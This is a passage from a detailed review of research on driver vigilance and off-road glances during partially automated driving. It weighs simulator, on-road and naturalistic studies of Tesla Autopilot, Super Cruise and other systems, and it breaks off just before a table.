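The German experiment bears on the dispute over whether supervising is too dull or too taxing. Its participants did the same hazard task in the automated hour and the manual one, and they rated the automated hour as less work. Participants in the 2018 Texas Tech experiment called their task demanding, but that may be due more to spotting difficult hazards at speed than to sitting in a car that drives itself.

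### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but Demanding*, tested whether drivers supervising automation drift off because they have too little to do or wear out because watching is hard work. A small extra task might help in the first case but should make things worse in the second. They also wanted to find a countermeasure that a carmaker could use.

Mishler and Chen recruited 117 students with driver's licenses, whose average age was 20.5, and showed each one a 45-minute video of a drive on a single 27-inch monitor. They told the students they were helping to train an automated vehicle. Oncoming cars passed about every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and 68 of them crossed the centerline. The students had to press the spacebar to sound a horn when they saw a car cross, and a press more than five seconds late counted as a miss.

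The researchers assigned the students at random to one of three conditions. The control group only watched for hazards. A second group also heard eight recorded general-knowledge questions at unpredictable points in the drive, such as "Is January the first month of the year?" The third group heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour, so they had to look around the scene to answer. Students answered each question aloud with yes or no, and no question coincided with a hazard.

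Averaged across the three groups, performance changed as follows, with 17 hazards in each quarter:

| Quarter of the drive | Hazards detected | False alarms | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98.7% | 2.7% | 1,028 ms |
| Second | 96.6% | 2.7% | 1,051 ms |
| Third | 93.4% | 3.5% | 1,115 ms |
| Fourth | 93.8% | 2.1% | 1,114 ms |

Participants did miss more hazards as they kept monitoring, but the increase was small. The average participant missed about 0.2 of the 17 hazards in the first quarter and 1.1 in the third. Detection did not fall further after that. Reactions slowed by 86 milliseconds, about the time a car at 65 mph takes to travel eight feet. The change in false alarms could be due to chance.

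People who heard the general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the 68 hazards, compared with 94.5% in each of the other two groups. On average, they missed between one and two hazards, while the others missed nearly four. Their detection rate fell between the first and second quarters and then held steady, whereas the other groups' rates kept falling until the third. Responses slowed by similar amounts in all three groups.

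Mishler and Chen report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that goes with one factor after removing the variation due to the others. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The effect of time on detection was 0.13 overall, 0.23 for the control group, 0.15 for the group given road questions and 0.07 for the group given general-knowledge questions. The effect size for the difference in detection between the groups over the whole drive was 0.09. The most relevant figure is the interaction, which measures whether the groups declined at different rates, and it was only 0.04 (p = 0.031).

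#### Why they blame both exhaustion and disengagement

The results fitted neither prediction. Neither set of questions made the decline steeper, as any added task should have done if watching simply used up a limited mental resource. The road questions did not help at all, but if the problem were simply too little stimulation, both sets should have helped, and the road questions should have helped more because they were more engaging.

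Mishler and Chen argue that drivers both disengage and run low on mental resources. A question rouses a bored driver but also uses some of the driver's capacity. General-knowledge questions are heard, so drivers can keep their eyes on the road and benefit with little interference. Road questions make drivers search the scene, which competes with watching for hazards and cancels the benefit. Mishler and Chen also cite their signal detection results. Participants became less able to tell hazards from ordinary cars, which they attribute to depleted resources, and more reluctant to respond, which they attribute to disengagement. Questionnaires showed that participants were more distressed and, especially, less engaged after the drive than before it.

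This account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than "convergent evidence for both" suggests. The idea that the benefit and cost cancelled out is an after-the-fact explanation, and some mixture of the two would have fitted almost any result from the road questions. A stronger test would use spoken questions about driving that people can answer without looking for anything. Eight yes-or-no questions in 45 minutes is also a very light load, so the experiment is a weak test of the idea that heavy added work wears people out.

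People who heard the general-knowledge questions had better sensitivity over the whole drive, but its rate of decline did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.114). Mishler and Chen warn that false alarms were scarce and varied widely from person to person, which makes these measures unreliable. Their analysis also does not account for attention lapses, which can look like changes in both sensitivity and response bias.

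The growing reluctance may also have come from participants learning to expect fewer hazards, which appeared about three times a minute during practice but 1.7 times a minute in the main drive. Mishler and Chen reply that the group given general-knowledge questions had the same practice but shifted less, which reasonably answers part of the objection.

#### What the result does not license

The experiment doesn't show that picking up a phone helps drivers stay alert. The task that helped was spoken, took seconds, and left the hands and eyes free, and the experimenters timed it so that it never coincided with a hazard. Texting takes the eyes and hands, can go on for as long as the driver likes, and will sometimes overlap with a hazard. Even the road questions, a brief task that drew on vision, brought no benefit, though drivers were still looking at the road scene.

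Older work that Mishler and Chen review shows a similar pattern. In simulated truck driving, a short voice task every 15 minutes improved performance (Drory, 1985), and people on long, monotonous drives also did better with quiz questions or word association. Continuous tasks that load memory tend to do harm. Helton and Russell found that vigilance declined faster when they added memory tasks to a laboratory monitoring task, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues found that phone use during manual driving was associated with poorer hazard detection and more collisions.

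Small interruptions do not always help, either. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, people watched 8 to 20 gray disks fade and return, and looked for any that stayed faint too long. Some also had to respond when a red circle flashed. People usually miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, and the red circles narrowed this gap only because people missed more of the common targets.

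*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (2026), a University of Washington dissertation, reviews 52 studies of ways to sustain vigilance and sorts them into 18 strategies. It rates sleep and breaks, things people ingest, mindfulness and changes in the task as the most sustainable outside the laboratory. Mishler and Chen's questions are roughly a change in the task. Nobody seems to have tested them over weeks, and drivers who like the car's quiz at first may well switch it off within days.

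### What these designs can bear

Most participants were students. Those in Mishler and Chen's experiment were about 20 and took part for course credit, and the 2019 Texas Tech sample consisted entirely of students. Young adults have less driving experience to draw on when judging whether another car is a threat. The participants were also new to the system they were supervising, while an owner knows where a particular car tends to go wrong but may also have stopped expecting it to. It is unclear whether owners would do better or worse, and testing more students would not settle this.

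Participants also knew what to look for. Every hazard in Mishler and Chen's video was a car crossing the centerline, and in the Texas Tech task it was a badly stopped vehicle. Jalal Eddine and colleagues instead gave 27 people ten-minute drives in both modes with no hazard to report, then a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed. People had looked at more billboards under automation and remembered more of them. Telling people to look for one kind of car may therefore keep them more focused on the road than they would otherwise be.

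Pressing a button shows whether someone noticed a hazard. These experiments didn't measure what a driver has to do next, which is to decide that the car won't deal with the problem, find the pedal or the wheel, and brake or steer by the right amount. The Texas Tech participants were explicitly told they could ignore the pedals, and Mishler and Chen acknowledge that their participants watched a video instead of operating a simulator. Missing a hazard on the button task is strong evidence that a driver would have reacted late, but detecting one is much weaker evidence that the driver would have avoided a crash.

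One of the Texas Tech researchers told KTTZ that people in simulators typically behave much as they would in real life, "if not better". He may be right that any difference is for the better, since participants know that someone is measuring them. But fear can also keep drivers watching, and a simulator causes little fear because no one can get hurt.

The simulators differ most from real driving in how often hazards appear. Mishler and Chen's participants saw one about every 40 seconds, and those in the 2018 Texas Tech experiment saw one roughly every two and a half minutes. The driver of a real car may need to step in less than once every two hours, about 200 times less often than hazards appeared in Mishler and Chen's video. Frequent hazards keep people expecting the next one, so the simulators may understate how many hazards drivers miss. But having to judge many cars in quick succession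 also makes vigilance decline faster, so the simulators may overstate how quickly drivers get worse, and the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

Of the 20 papers that *Underload on the Road* tabulates, nine include an experiment with a single critical event per drive. This is closer to what a driver faces than frequent hazards are, but it gives only one reaction per person, so researchers can't trace how each person's performance declines during the drive. To measure the effect of time, they have to compare different people after drives of different lengths. Saxby and colleagues did this in 2013 with 168 participants and drives of 10 and 30 minutes.

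Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed driving experiments and found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers were using to study vigilance at the wheel. They also found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulator and on-road experiments. Greenlee's group closed the first gap by bringing the classic task into a simulated car, where drivers monitor a steady stream of events, only a few of which are targets. The results are easy to compare with Mackworth's, but they partly measure how people perform on a vigilance test that looks like a road.

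## Does the same decline appear on real roads?

The same decline probably appears on real roads, but the evidence is weaker than in simulators. In the best on-road test, drivers' responses to a detection task slowed as they drove, and slowed more with the automation on. Studies of ordinary driving have found less to worry about. A team that filmed commuters for weeks saw only a small and uncertain rise in signs of fatigue, and an MIT study of Tesla drivers found no case of a driver reacting too late.

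### Four cars on the highway

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) tested drivers on real roads in a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue. Participants did a detection response task while driving manually and while using partial automation. Their responses slowed over eight consecutive periods, and slowed more with automation on than in manual driving.

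Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies of partial automation, including this one. For this study, they list 71 drivers, with an average age of about 41, and 160 minutes of driving. They report that response times did not differ overall between the two modes but rose faster under automation.

Both results can be true. Suppose response times rise steadily during a drive, from 440 to 460 milliseconds for manual drivers and from 430 to 470 for drivers using partial automation. Both groups average 450 milliseconds, but the drivers using automation have slowed twice as much. A study that reports only averages would find no effect of automation.

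This may have happened in an earlier paper, *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), which also tested 71 people in four partially automated cars. The study found no difference between modes in response times, heart rate or heart rate variability. The two papers report the same numbers of men and women and share two researchers, so they probably describe the same drivers. Each of Lohani's drives lasted about 20 minutes, according to Biondi and Jajo's *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*. If the drivers are the same, the eight periods may cover several short drives, and the result may not apply to two unbroken hours on the highway.

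Drivers responded most slowly in the Volvo, and response times changed at different rates in different cars. Biondi and colleagues attribute these differences to the design of the cars' interfaces. That is plausible, but the cars also differ in size, ride and noise. The results cover how fast people responded, not how many signals they missed.

Two hour-long simulator experiments in the meta-analysis show the same pattern. In one, with 48 drivers, those using automation responded more slowly after 40 minutes. In the other, with 58 drivers, the automated group responded faster than the manual group for the first ten minutes but not after that.

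### Before and after weeks of commuting

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded by North American motor clubs, sponsored a longer study at the University of Utah. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, recruited 30 people who had never used partial automation. Each commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five cars, mostly Teslas, Volvos and Nissans. The researchers tested them on the highway at the beginning and end of that period.

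In these tests, the signal for the detection response task was a buzz on the driver's forearm every three to five seconds. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and a researcher rode along. Each person drove manually and with automation on two interstates near Salt Lake City. I-15 is straight and busy, while the chosen part of I-80 winds through mountains. Average response times and the share of buzzes that drivers answered were:

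| Highway and session | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| I-15, first session | 431 ms, 97% | 476 ms, 95% |
| I-15, after 6–8 weeks | 419 ms, 98% | 439 ms, 97% |
| I-80, first session | 435 ms, 96% | 483 ms, 94% |
| I-80, after 6–8 weeks | 434 ms, 98% | 479 ms, 94% |

With automation on, drivers responded to buzzes about 40 milliseconds more slowly and missed slightly more of them. After weeks of practice, the gap in response times fell from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight highway but hardly changed on the winding one.

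The effect of automation is small, about a sixth of the ordinary spread in response times. Its statistical significance is also probably overstated, because the analysis allowed the 30 drivers to differ in their average response time but not in how strongly automation affected them. The change on I-15 is more doubtful because it depends on a difference between differences (p = 0.02).

The brain recordings showed no difference between manual and automated driving, or between the first and last sessions. The team measured theta waves at the front of the head, which tend to strengthen with mental effort, and alpha waves further back, which tend to strengthen when people engage less with what they see. These measures may be too coarse to detect small differences. Theta was clearly stronger when people were driving than when they were parked, and alpha was much stronger when they closed their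 eyes, but alpha did not differ reliably between driving and sitting in a parked car with eyes open.

### What a slow response means

Strayer and colleagues interpret slower responses to the buzzer as a sign of more attention to driving, reasoning that supervising the car leaves less attention for the buzzer. They conclude that drivers may attend to the road more under automation, and that the faster responses on I-15 after weeks of practice show that attention to driving fell. An earlier Utah report for the AAA Foundation by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, *Drivers Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, used the task in the same way. Its drivers could not use phones or do anything else distracting, so the researchers assumed that any attention drawn away from the buzzer had gone to driving.

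Biondi and colleagues interpret slower responses in the opposite way, as a loss of vigilance. Strayer and McDonnell are authors of both studies. In the thesis *Temporal Analysis of Driver Response Time and Physiological Performance Measures*, Mahmoodzadeh (2024), another of Biondi's co-authors, describes the change over time as rising cognitive load.

The detection task alone cannot answer this question, because busy and drowsy drivers both press the button late. Vasta and Biondi acknowledge this and advise using the task only alongside other measures. In the studies they pooled, behavioral tests, nearly all of them detection response tasks, suggest slightly higher workload under automation, while physiological measures and participants' own ratings show no reliable difference. Only two of the eight behavioral studies individually found a significant difference, and there were signs that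 journals had favored positive findings.

Higher workload is a good explanation for the results of the first Utah session, because newcomers were operating an unfamiliar system and the gap narrowed on the easier road once they knew the car. It explains the slowing within a drive that Biondi and colleagues found less well, because people usually find a system easier to operate as they go along. Drowsiness is a simpler explanation for that slowing. In the hour-long simulator experiment with 48 people, responses slowed after 40 minutes of automation and alpha waves rose, which also suggests fatigue.

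The buzzer task can also miss an increase in the time drivers spend looking away from the road, which matters a great deal for safety, because a driver can feel a buzz on the arm while reading a touchscreen. Biondi and Jajo had 30 people, mostly in their early twenties, drive a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on Ontario's Highway 401 for about 40 minutes in each mode. Response times averaged 541 milliseconds with Autopilot and 551 without, and drivers answered 91.1% and 93.8% of the buzzes, respectively. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit none. The factor for response times was 0.33, so the data were three times as likely if the modes did not differ. The factor for accuracy was 0.52, which is close to no evidence either way. Heart rate and blinking did not change either, but drivers spent about twice as long looking away from the road with Autopilot.

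The detection response task is also somewhat noisy. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* examined how consistent such measures are when researchers repeat them on real highways. Reliability was excellent for alpha waves, good for heart measures, and only moderate for the detection response task. This noise makes real differences between drivers or sessions harder to find.

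### Fatigue and fidgeting on the way to work

Between the two test sessions, cameras filmed the Utah drivers on their commutes. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation on the interstate as often as they felt comfortable, but on one randomly chosen day each week the driver had to leave it off. The researchers coded video from each of these days and from another day in the same week with similar weather, for a total of 297 hours of highway driving. While coders marked the drivers' behavior, painter's tape covered the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on. They removed the tape only for a second viewing. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) reports the same part of the study in a journal, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

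The design lets researchers compare driving with the automation to manual driving, both on the day when the driver had no choice and at times when the driver could have used the automation but chose not to.

| Share of driving time | Automation on | Manual by instruction | Manual by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | 1.85% | 1.15% | 0.47% |
| Fidgeting | 6.9% | 8.8% | 4.6% |

Signs of fatigue included yawning, heavy eyelids and a nodding head. Fidgeting included touching the face or hair, reaching for objects, eating and drinking. Some researchers regard fidgeting as a sign of a wandering mind, and others as a way of staying awake.

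Drivers looked tired four times as often with automation on as when they chose to drive manually, and they fidgeted more. Both differences were statistically significant. (The fidgeting result is reversed in the report's discussion chapter, but the averages and the results chapter agree.) Drivers fidgeted most on days when they had to drive manually, but neither tiredness nor fidgeting differed significantly between those days and driving with automation.

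Drivers' choices about when to use automation explain much of the gap between the two manual conditions. They used it about 73% of the time in easy conditions and 61% when two or more things, such as slow traffic and rain, made driving harder. Manual driving by choice therefore included more of the difficult stretches, when few people yawn or eat.

The compulsory days are a fairer comparison but an imperfect one, because they included both hard and easy stretches, while the automated driving was mostly on easy ones. Comparing whole days avoids this problem. Weighted by hours of video, drivers showed signs of fatigue about 1.5% of the time on days with automation available and 1.2% on days without it. They fidgeted about 6.3% of the time on days with automation available and 8.8% on days without it.

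The AAA report's summary states that automation did not affect fatigue or fidgeting, but this is too strong a claim for fatigue. Average fatigue was higher with automation on than on days when drivers had to drive manually, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true effect could be zero or a doubling. The study does make a large increase unlikely on commutes of this length, but it provides little evidence about a four-hour drive at night.

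Fatigue did not change over the weeks. Fidgeting increased from about 5% of driving time in the first week to more than 8% in the last three. Tasks that occupy the hands and eyes, mostly on phones, also increased. Both rose about as much in manual driving as in automated driving. The drivers seem to have relaxed in the borrowed car whether or not it was steering, and perhaps forgotten the cameras.

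Warnings from the cars also became more frequent, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to driving. The average rose from 0.21 a minute in the first week to 0.37 in the fifth, but fell to 0.20 in the seventh. By then only 17 drivers remained, so a change in who was driving may explain part of the pattern. In most of these cars, the warnings depended on force on the steering wheel, which is a poor guide to attention.

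The drivers' own reports support the idea of attention lapses more than the video does. At the end of the study, 20 of the 29 respondents agreed that their minds tended to wander with the automation on. Their ratings of mind wandering were no higher than in the first survey, so the habit seems to have started almost at once. More than half also said they would rely heavily on the automation if they were tired or distracted. Tired drivers may therefore be more likely to switch it on, which would make automation look more tiring than it is.

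### Autopilot takeovers and functional vigilance

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT made the main case that drivers keep watching well enough. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), they recorded people driving Teslas as they normally would. They studied "functional vigilance", meaning whether drivers dealt properly with the difficult situations they met, rather than how quickly drivers noticed artificial signals.

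The researchers began with 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot disengaged. Several people reviewed each one until they agreed on whether it involved a challenging situation, which the team called "tricky", and how the driver had responded. About 8,700 were tricky. Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology site Slashdot, gives the results:

| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
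|---|---|
| Acted before the problem developed | 90.6% |
| Reacted to the problem in good time | 4.5% |
| Reacted slowly, or missed it | 0% |
| Other | 4.9% |

Fridman and colleagues analyzed data from 323,384 miles of driving, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. They concluded that the drivers' trust in the system had not made them noticeably worse at supervising it.

There is good evidence that these drivers knew a lot about when not to use Autopilot and usually took over before they had to. The Utah commuters showed the same skill by using automation less in harder conditions. Vigilance experiments don't let people make these choices, so they probably understate how well people manage the risk on a real road.

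The study is much weaker evidence on whether drivers would notice a surprise. Only 4.5% of the tricky situations, or about 390, involved a driver reacting to a problem that had already developed. The 90.6% figure mostly reflects good planning. Tricky situations also came up about once every 13 Autopilot miles, far more often than the rare failures a supervising driver has to catch.

The sample leaves out the most worrying cases because it contains only moments when Autopilot disengaged, and a driver who fails to notice a hazard has no reason to disengage it. If the car handles the hazard anyway, or another driver swerves, the lapse isn't recorded, so a driver could often be inattentive and still have a perfect record.

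When a sample contains no events, the true rate could still be as high as about three per sample. Even taken at face value, then, zero misses in roughly 112,500 Autopilot miles is compatible with one miss every 37,500 miles, a distance many drivers would cover in a few years. The study also had no matching record of manual driving, and it does not show whether responses got worse as a drive went on.

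Elon Musk cited the MIT study's results in Autopilot's defense. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objected that the results fell well short of showing that safety concerns were unfounded, and that the research avoided the difficult questions about how people interact with automation. The first objection is right, but the second is too harsh, because the study's figures do measure part of how people use the system.

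Later MIT research found that drivers' off-road glances were longer on average with Autopilot on, according to ScienceAlert. The researchers suggested that drivers may misunderstand what the system can do, and that its good performance may reinforce the mistake. This is consistent with the 2019 result, because a driver can look at the touchscreen for three seconds on a quiet stretch and still take over in good time at the next roadworks. The glance is dangerous if a hazard appears during those three seconds.

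### Why the methods disagree

The detection response task may itself keep drivers alert, since it requires about 900 responses an hour. In Mishler and Chen's study, students benefited from just eight questions in 45 minutes. If the task's buzzer rouses drivers in a similar way, it should help most during partial automation, when they have the least to do. The on-road studies would then understate how much drivers' attention fades without prompts.

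Real traffic also interrupts the monotony that makes vigilance decline, because curves, trucks and merging cars bring attention back. The Utah results on the two highways show how much the road matters. On-road testing adds further breaks. Each Utah condition took about 16 minutes, judging by the number of buzzes, and drivers then pulled over so that the researcher could check the electrodes. Drives that short may end before the full vigilance decrement appears, and the breaks may undo part of it. Such a test could easily miss an effect of time even if it found an effect of automation.

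The studies also cover different lengths of time. Biondi and colleagues measured how people's responses slow during a drive. Strayer and colleagues compared the first drive with one several weeks later, when people knew the car better. Vasta and Biondi compare the faster responses Strayer's team found with the slowing in other experiments, as though both had happened within a single drive, and describe the evidence on change over time as mixed. But people can become quicker at supervising a car over two months and still respond more slowly as each trip goes on.

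## Do drivers look away from the road longer when the automation is on?

Drivers usually look away from the road longer with partial automation on. Most on-road studies find this, and the increase is clearest in the longest glances. It appears almost as soon as drivers switch the system on, so fatigue from a long spell of monitoring can't be the main cause. It is harder to tell how much of the increase the automation itself causes, because drivers choose when to use it.

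### Length and pattern

Research on distraction often uses two seconds as a threshold for glances away from the road. A car at 70 mph travels about 63 meters in that time. In a study that filmed the drivers of 100 cars, single glances longer than two seconds significantly raised the risk of a crash, according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021). The US road-safety regulator's guidelines therefore advise against in-car devices that make drivers look away for more than two seconds at a time or 12 seconds in all.

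Limiting the length of each glance doesn't limit the total time a driver looks away, which also affects the risk of a crash. Suppose a driver looks at a touchscreen for 1.5 seconds, looks up for half a second, and does this three times. Each glance is shorter than two seconds, but the driver watches the road for only 1.5 of the six seconds, while the car travels 188 meters. *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways* (Anderson, Glaser and Klauer, 2024) cites a 2012 finding by Klauer and colleagues that looking away for more than two seconds out of six doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash.

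Automation can lengthen the longest glances, or the total time spent looking away, without changing the average glance.

### A week of commuting with Autopilot

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy stretch of interstate, and told them to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. Glances coded from video showed that the drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, single glances away from the road were longer, and so was the longest total time drivers looked away within a cluster of glances.

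Vasta and Biondi report that the average total time per cluster did not differ between the modes. An average can stay the same while the longest clusters get longer. Ten clusters of two seconds average two seconds, and so do nine of 1.7 seconds and one of 4.7. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation makes drivers more willing to take these long "outlier" glances. Their evidence is thin, though, because very long glances are rare and each person drove for only about 13 minutes a day on five days. The whole group drove for roughly 11 hours, with and without Autopilot combined.

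Anderson and colleagues measured the difference in seconds, with a sample that was almost as small. They took video of 12 Tesla owners around Washington, DC, and compared 439 half-minute segments with the automation on to 332 with it off. All the segments came from surface streets, with approach speeds between 20 and 55 mph. Their broad definition of "off-road" includes every look away from the road ahead, while their narrow one leaves out looks at mirrors, side windows and the instrument panel, which are usually part of driving.

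| Average per 30 seconds | On, broad | Off, broad | On, narrow | Off, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time looking away | 6.88 s | 4.58 s | 3.94 s | 2.05 s |
| Number of glances | 7.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Average glance | 0.90 s | 0.70 s | 0.88 s | 0.56 s |
| Longest glance | 1.79 s | 1.12 s | 1.39 s | 0.73 s |

With automation on, drivers looked away about 2.3 seconds more in each half-minute segment, and about four fifths of that extra time went to things unrelated to driving. The average glance lengthened by only a fifth of a second, but the longest glance in each segment grew by two thirds of a second, to an average of 1.79 seconds. Many segments therefore probably included a glance of more than two seconds.

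The effect of automation also varied with road layout. With automation on, drivers looked away for 2.9 seconds longer on stretches without an intersection and 3.7 seconds longer when going straight through one. There was no reliable difference when they turned. Drivers glanced away less often while crossing an intersection manually, but with automation on they did so only when they had to turn. This is worrying because pedestrians and crossing traffic appear at intersections whether or not the car is turning.

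Because the study had only 12 drivers, its results are less certain than they appear from the report's very low p-values. The sample also leaves out people whose cars have no automation. One of the three researchers works for General Motors, which sells a rival system, although the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute collected the data.

### What changes when drivers take over

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues at MIT (2021) studied 290 occasions on highways when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off and nothing urgent was happening. They compared each driver's glances just before the switch, while Autopilot was steering, with the same driver's glances just after it, while the driver was steering on the same road.

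The team used these glances to build a statistical model that estimates how long each glance lasts and where the driver looks next, allowing for differences between drivers. The model can generate realistic sequences of glances, which engineers could use to test a driver monitoring system.

Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on. Drivers checked mirrors and windows less often, and most of their off-road glances went down toward the lap or to the center screen. These were also the longest glances, and 22% of them lasted more than two seconds. In manual driving the figure was 4%, according to Ulitskaya, in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, who adds that two earlier studies of other cars with similar systems found 8% to 11%. (Her article describes the 290 disengagements as 290 people, which would make the study look much larger than it was.)

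The MIT drivers spent a smaller share of their time watching the road with Autopilot on. They looked at the screen for longer at a time, but their glances at the road were about as long as with Autopilot off.

The moments around a switch from Autopilot to manual driving may not represent the rest of a drive, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. A driver who is about to take over has probably started looking at the road already, which would make glances away from it shorter than usual on Autopilot. But people tend to take over for a reason, such as an exit or heavier traffic. The next few seconds of manual driving are then more demanding, which would shorten those glances too.

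### The change comes at once

Morando and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, tested whether drivers disengage because automation has been on for a long time. They filmed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways and coded where the drivers looked and how they held the wheel as they switched Autopilot on, used it, and switched it off.

Immediately after drivers engaged Autopilot, glances down and toward the center screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. These changes lasted until drivers were about to switch Autopilot off. The researchers conclude that engagement in driving fell immediately rather than gradually.

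The owners' behavior looks more like a decision, conscious or not, that the car needs less watching while it steers than like a vigilance decrement. If a vigilance decrement were the cause, drivers would watch the road closely at first and look away more as the minutes passed. The behavior fits the opportunity-cost account fairly well, since looking at a screen interferes less with driving as soon as the car takes over the steering.

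Some drivers may have switched Autopilot on in order to look at something. A driver who wants to type in an address might engage the system first, and the camera would then record a jump in glances at the screen straight after engagement. That driver already wanted to look away, though the automation still made it easier to do so. Under either explanation, drivers choose to look away, so limiting how long they can use the system without a break would probably do little to prevent it.

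The result does not show that drivers avoid the vigilance decrement, because someone can stare at the road and still respond more slowly to what is on it, as the on-road detection tests suggest drivers do. The owners had also used Autopilot before, so a habit that took months to form would look like an immediate change in the footage. A simulator study by Miller and Boyle, listed by Vasta and Biondi, provides some contrary evidence on glances. In it, 48 people drove for 40 minutes on each of three days. Average glance length did not differ overall between automated and manual driving, but it increased between the first and last parts of the automated drives and not during the manual ones.

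### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

Many cars judge whether drivers are paying attention by checking whether they are holding the steering wheel, which makes sense only if drivers who hold the wheel also watch the road. In *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) looked for this link by putting cameras in the cars of 16 Tesla owners for three consecutive days. The owners used Autopilot every day, mostly on highways.

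Some owners mostly kept their hands on the wheel and the others mostly took them off, but this was unrelated to where they looked. With 16 people, a modest link could easily go undetected, but a strong one should have been visible. A wheel sensor would need a strong link to be useful for checking where drivers are looking.

Shutko and colleagues also found that the owners' off-road glances somewhat resembled those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, though the owners' glances varied much more. The resemblance is not very reassuring, because *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* links radio tuning to more long off-road glances. Most people also tune a radio for only a few seconds, whereas these owners were supposed to be supervising the whole time.

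### Super Cruise and its camera

Cadillac's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but uses a driver-facing camera to check that they are watching the road. For *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent a Cadillac CT6 to 14 people around Boston for a month each in 2018 and 2019. The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and the researchers analyzed 187 occasions when the system prompted the driver to take over.

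In the ten seconds before such a request, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time. In the last five seconds, 83% of their glances were on the road, 8% were on the instrument panel, and about 5% went down or to the center screen. Among the 16 Tesla owners, the share of glances down or to the center screen rose above 18% once Autopilot was on. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled different moments of a drive, but it suggests that drivers who take their hands off the wheel don't necessarily take their eyes off the road.

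When Super Cruise drivers looked down or at the center screen, though, their glances lasted 1.34 seconds on average, longer than the average off-road glance of Anderson's Tesla owners. If the camera helps, it may do so mainly by making such glances less frequent.

These studies alone are not enough to credit the camera with the difference. The Cadillac drivers used borrowed cars after researchers gave them half an hour of instruction and an hour of training on the road, while the Tesla drivers drove their own cars as they liked. Super Cruise also works only on highways that its maker has mapped. A proper test would give the same people both systems on the same roads, or switch the camera's alerts on for some drivers and off for others.

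The handover itself drew the drivers' eyes off the road. In the five seconds after Super Cruise asked them to take over, the share of glances on the road fell from 83% to 68%, and the share on the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were trying to find out why the system had stopped or what state it was in. The drivers' glances at the road also became shorter. The 85th-percentile duration, which 85% of glances fall below, dropped from about 6.6 seconds before the request to about 1.8 seconds after it.

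Unlike the Cadillac drivers, the Tesla drivers in the disengagement study watched the road more after they switched to manual. They had chosen to take over and already knew why, whereas the Cadillac drivers had to work out the reason at highway speed.

Off-road glances did not become reliably shorter after Super Cruise stopped steering. This does not necessarily contradict the Autopilot findings, because people were seldom driving fully manually afterward. In 89% of cases ACC still controlled the car's speed, and drivers could switch Super Cruise back on within the ten seconds the researchers coded. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long these drivers would look away with no automation.

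### The easy-road problem

Part of the increase in glance length may come from driving conditions rather than the automation. Drivers, including the Utah commuters, use automation more when driving is easy, and people look away more on easy roads with or without it. *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* (Morando, Victor and Dozza, 2019) found that drivers' glances depend closely on whether there is a car ahead and how light it is outside, as well as on the automation.

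Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements*, provide the best figures on the size of this problem. They used data from more than 100 Mercedes test cars, in which a camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes. The data covered 10,139 periods of touchscreen use: 8,655 in manual driving, 770 with adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone, and 714 with ACC and lane centering. On average, glances at the screen were 12% longer with ACC alone than in manual driving, and 20% longer with both features on. Using their model, they estimated that a typical glance lasted about 1.25 seconds in manual driving and 1.5 seconds with both features on.

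Ebel and colleagues found that the odds of a spell of touchscreen use including a glance of more than two seconds were 3.6 times as high with both features on as in manual driving. They estimate that the probability rose from about 28% to 59%. They compare their 263% increase in odds with a 425% increase in the MIT disengagement data and attribute the difference to how the data were collected. But the MIT figure is an increase in the share of individual glances, not in the odds per spell, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing.

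They then fitted a second model that takes account of speed and curves. Its coefficients imply the following chances that a spell of touchscreen use includes a glance of more than two seconds, on a typical trip:

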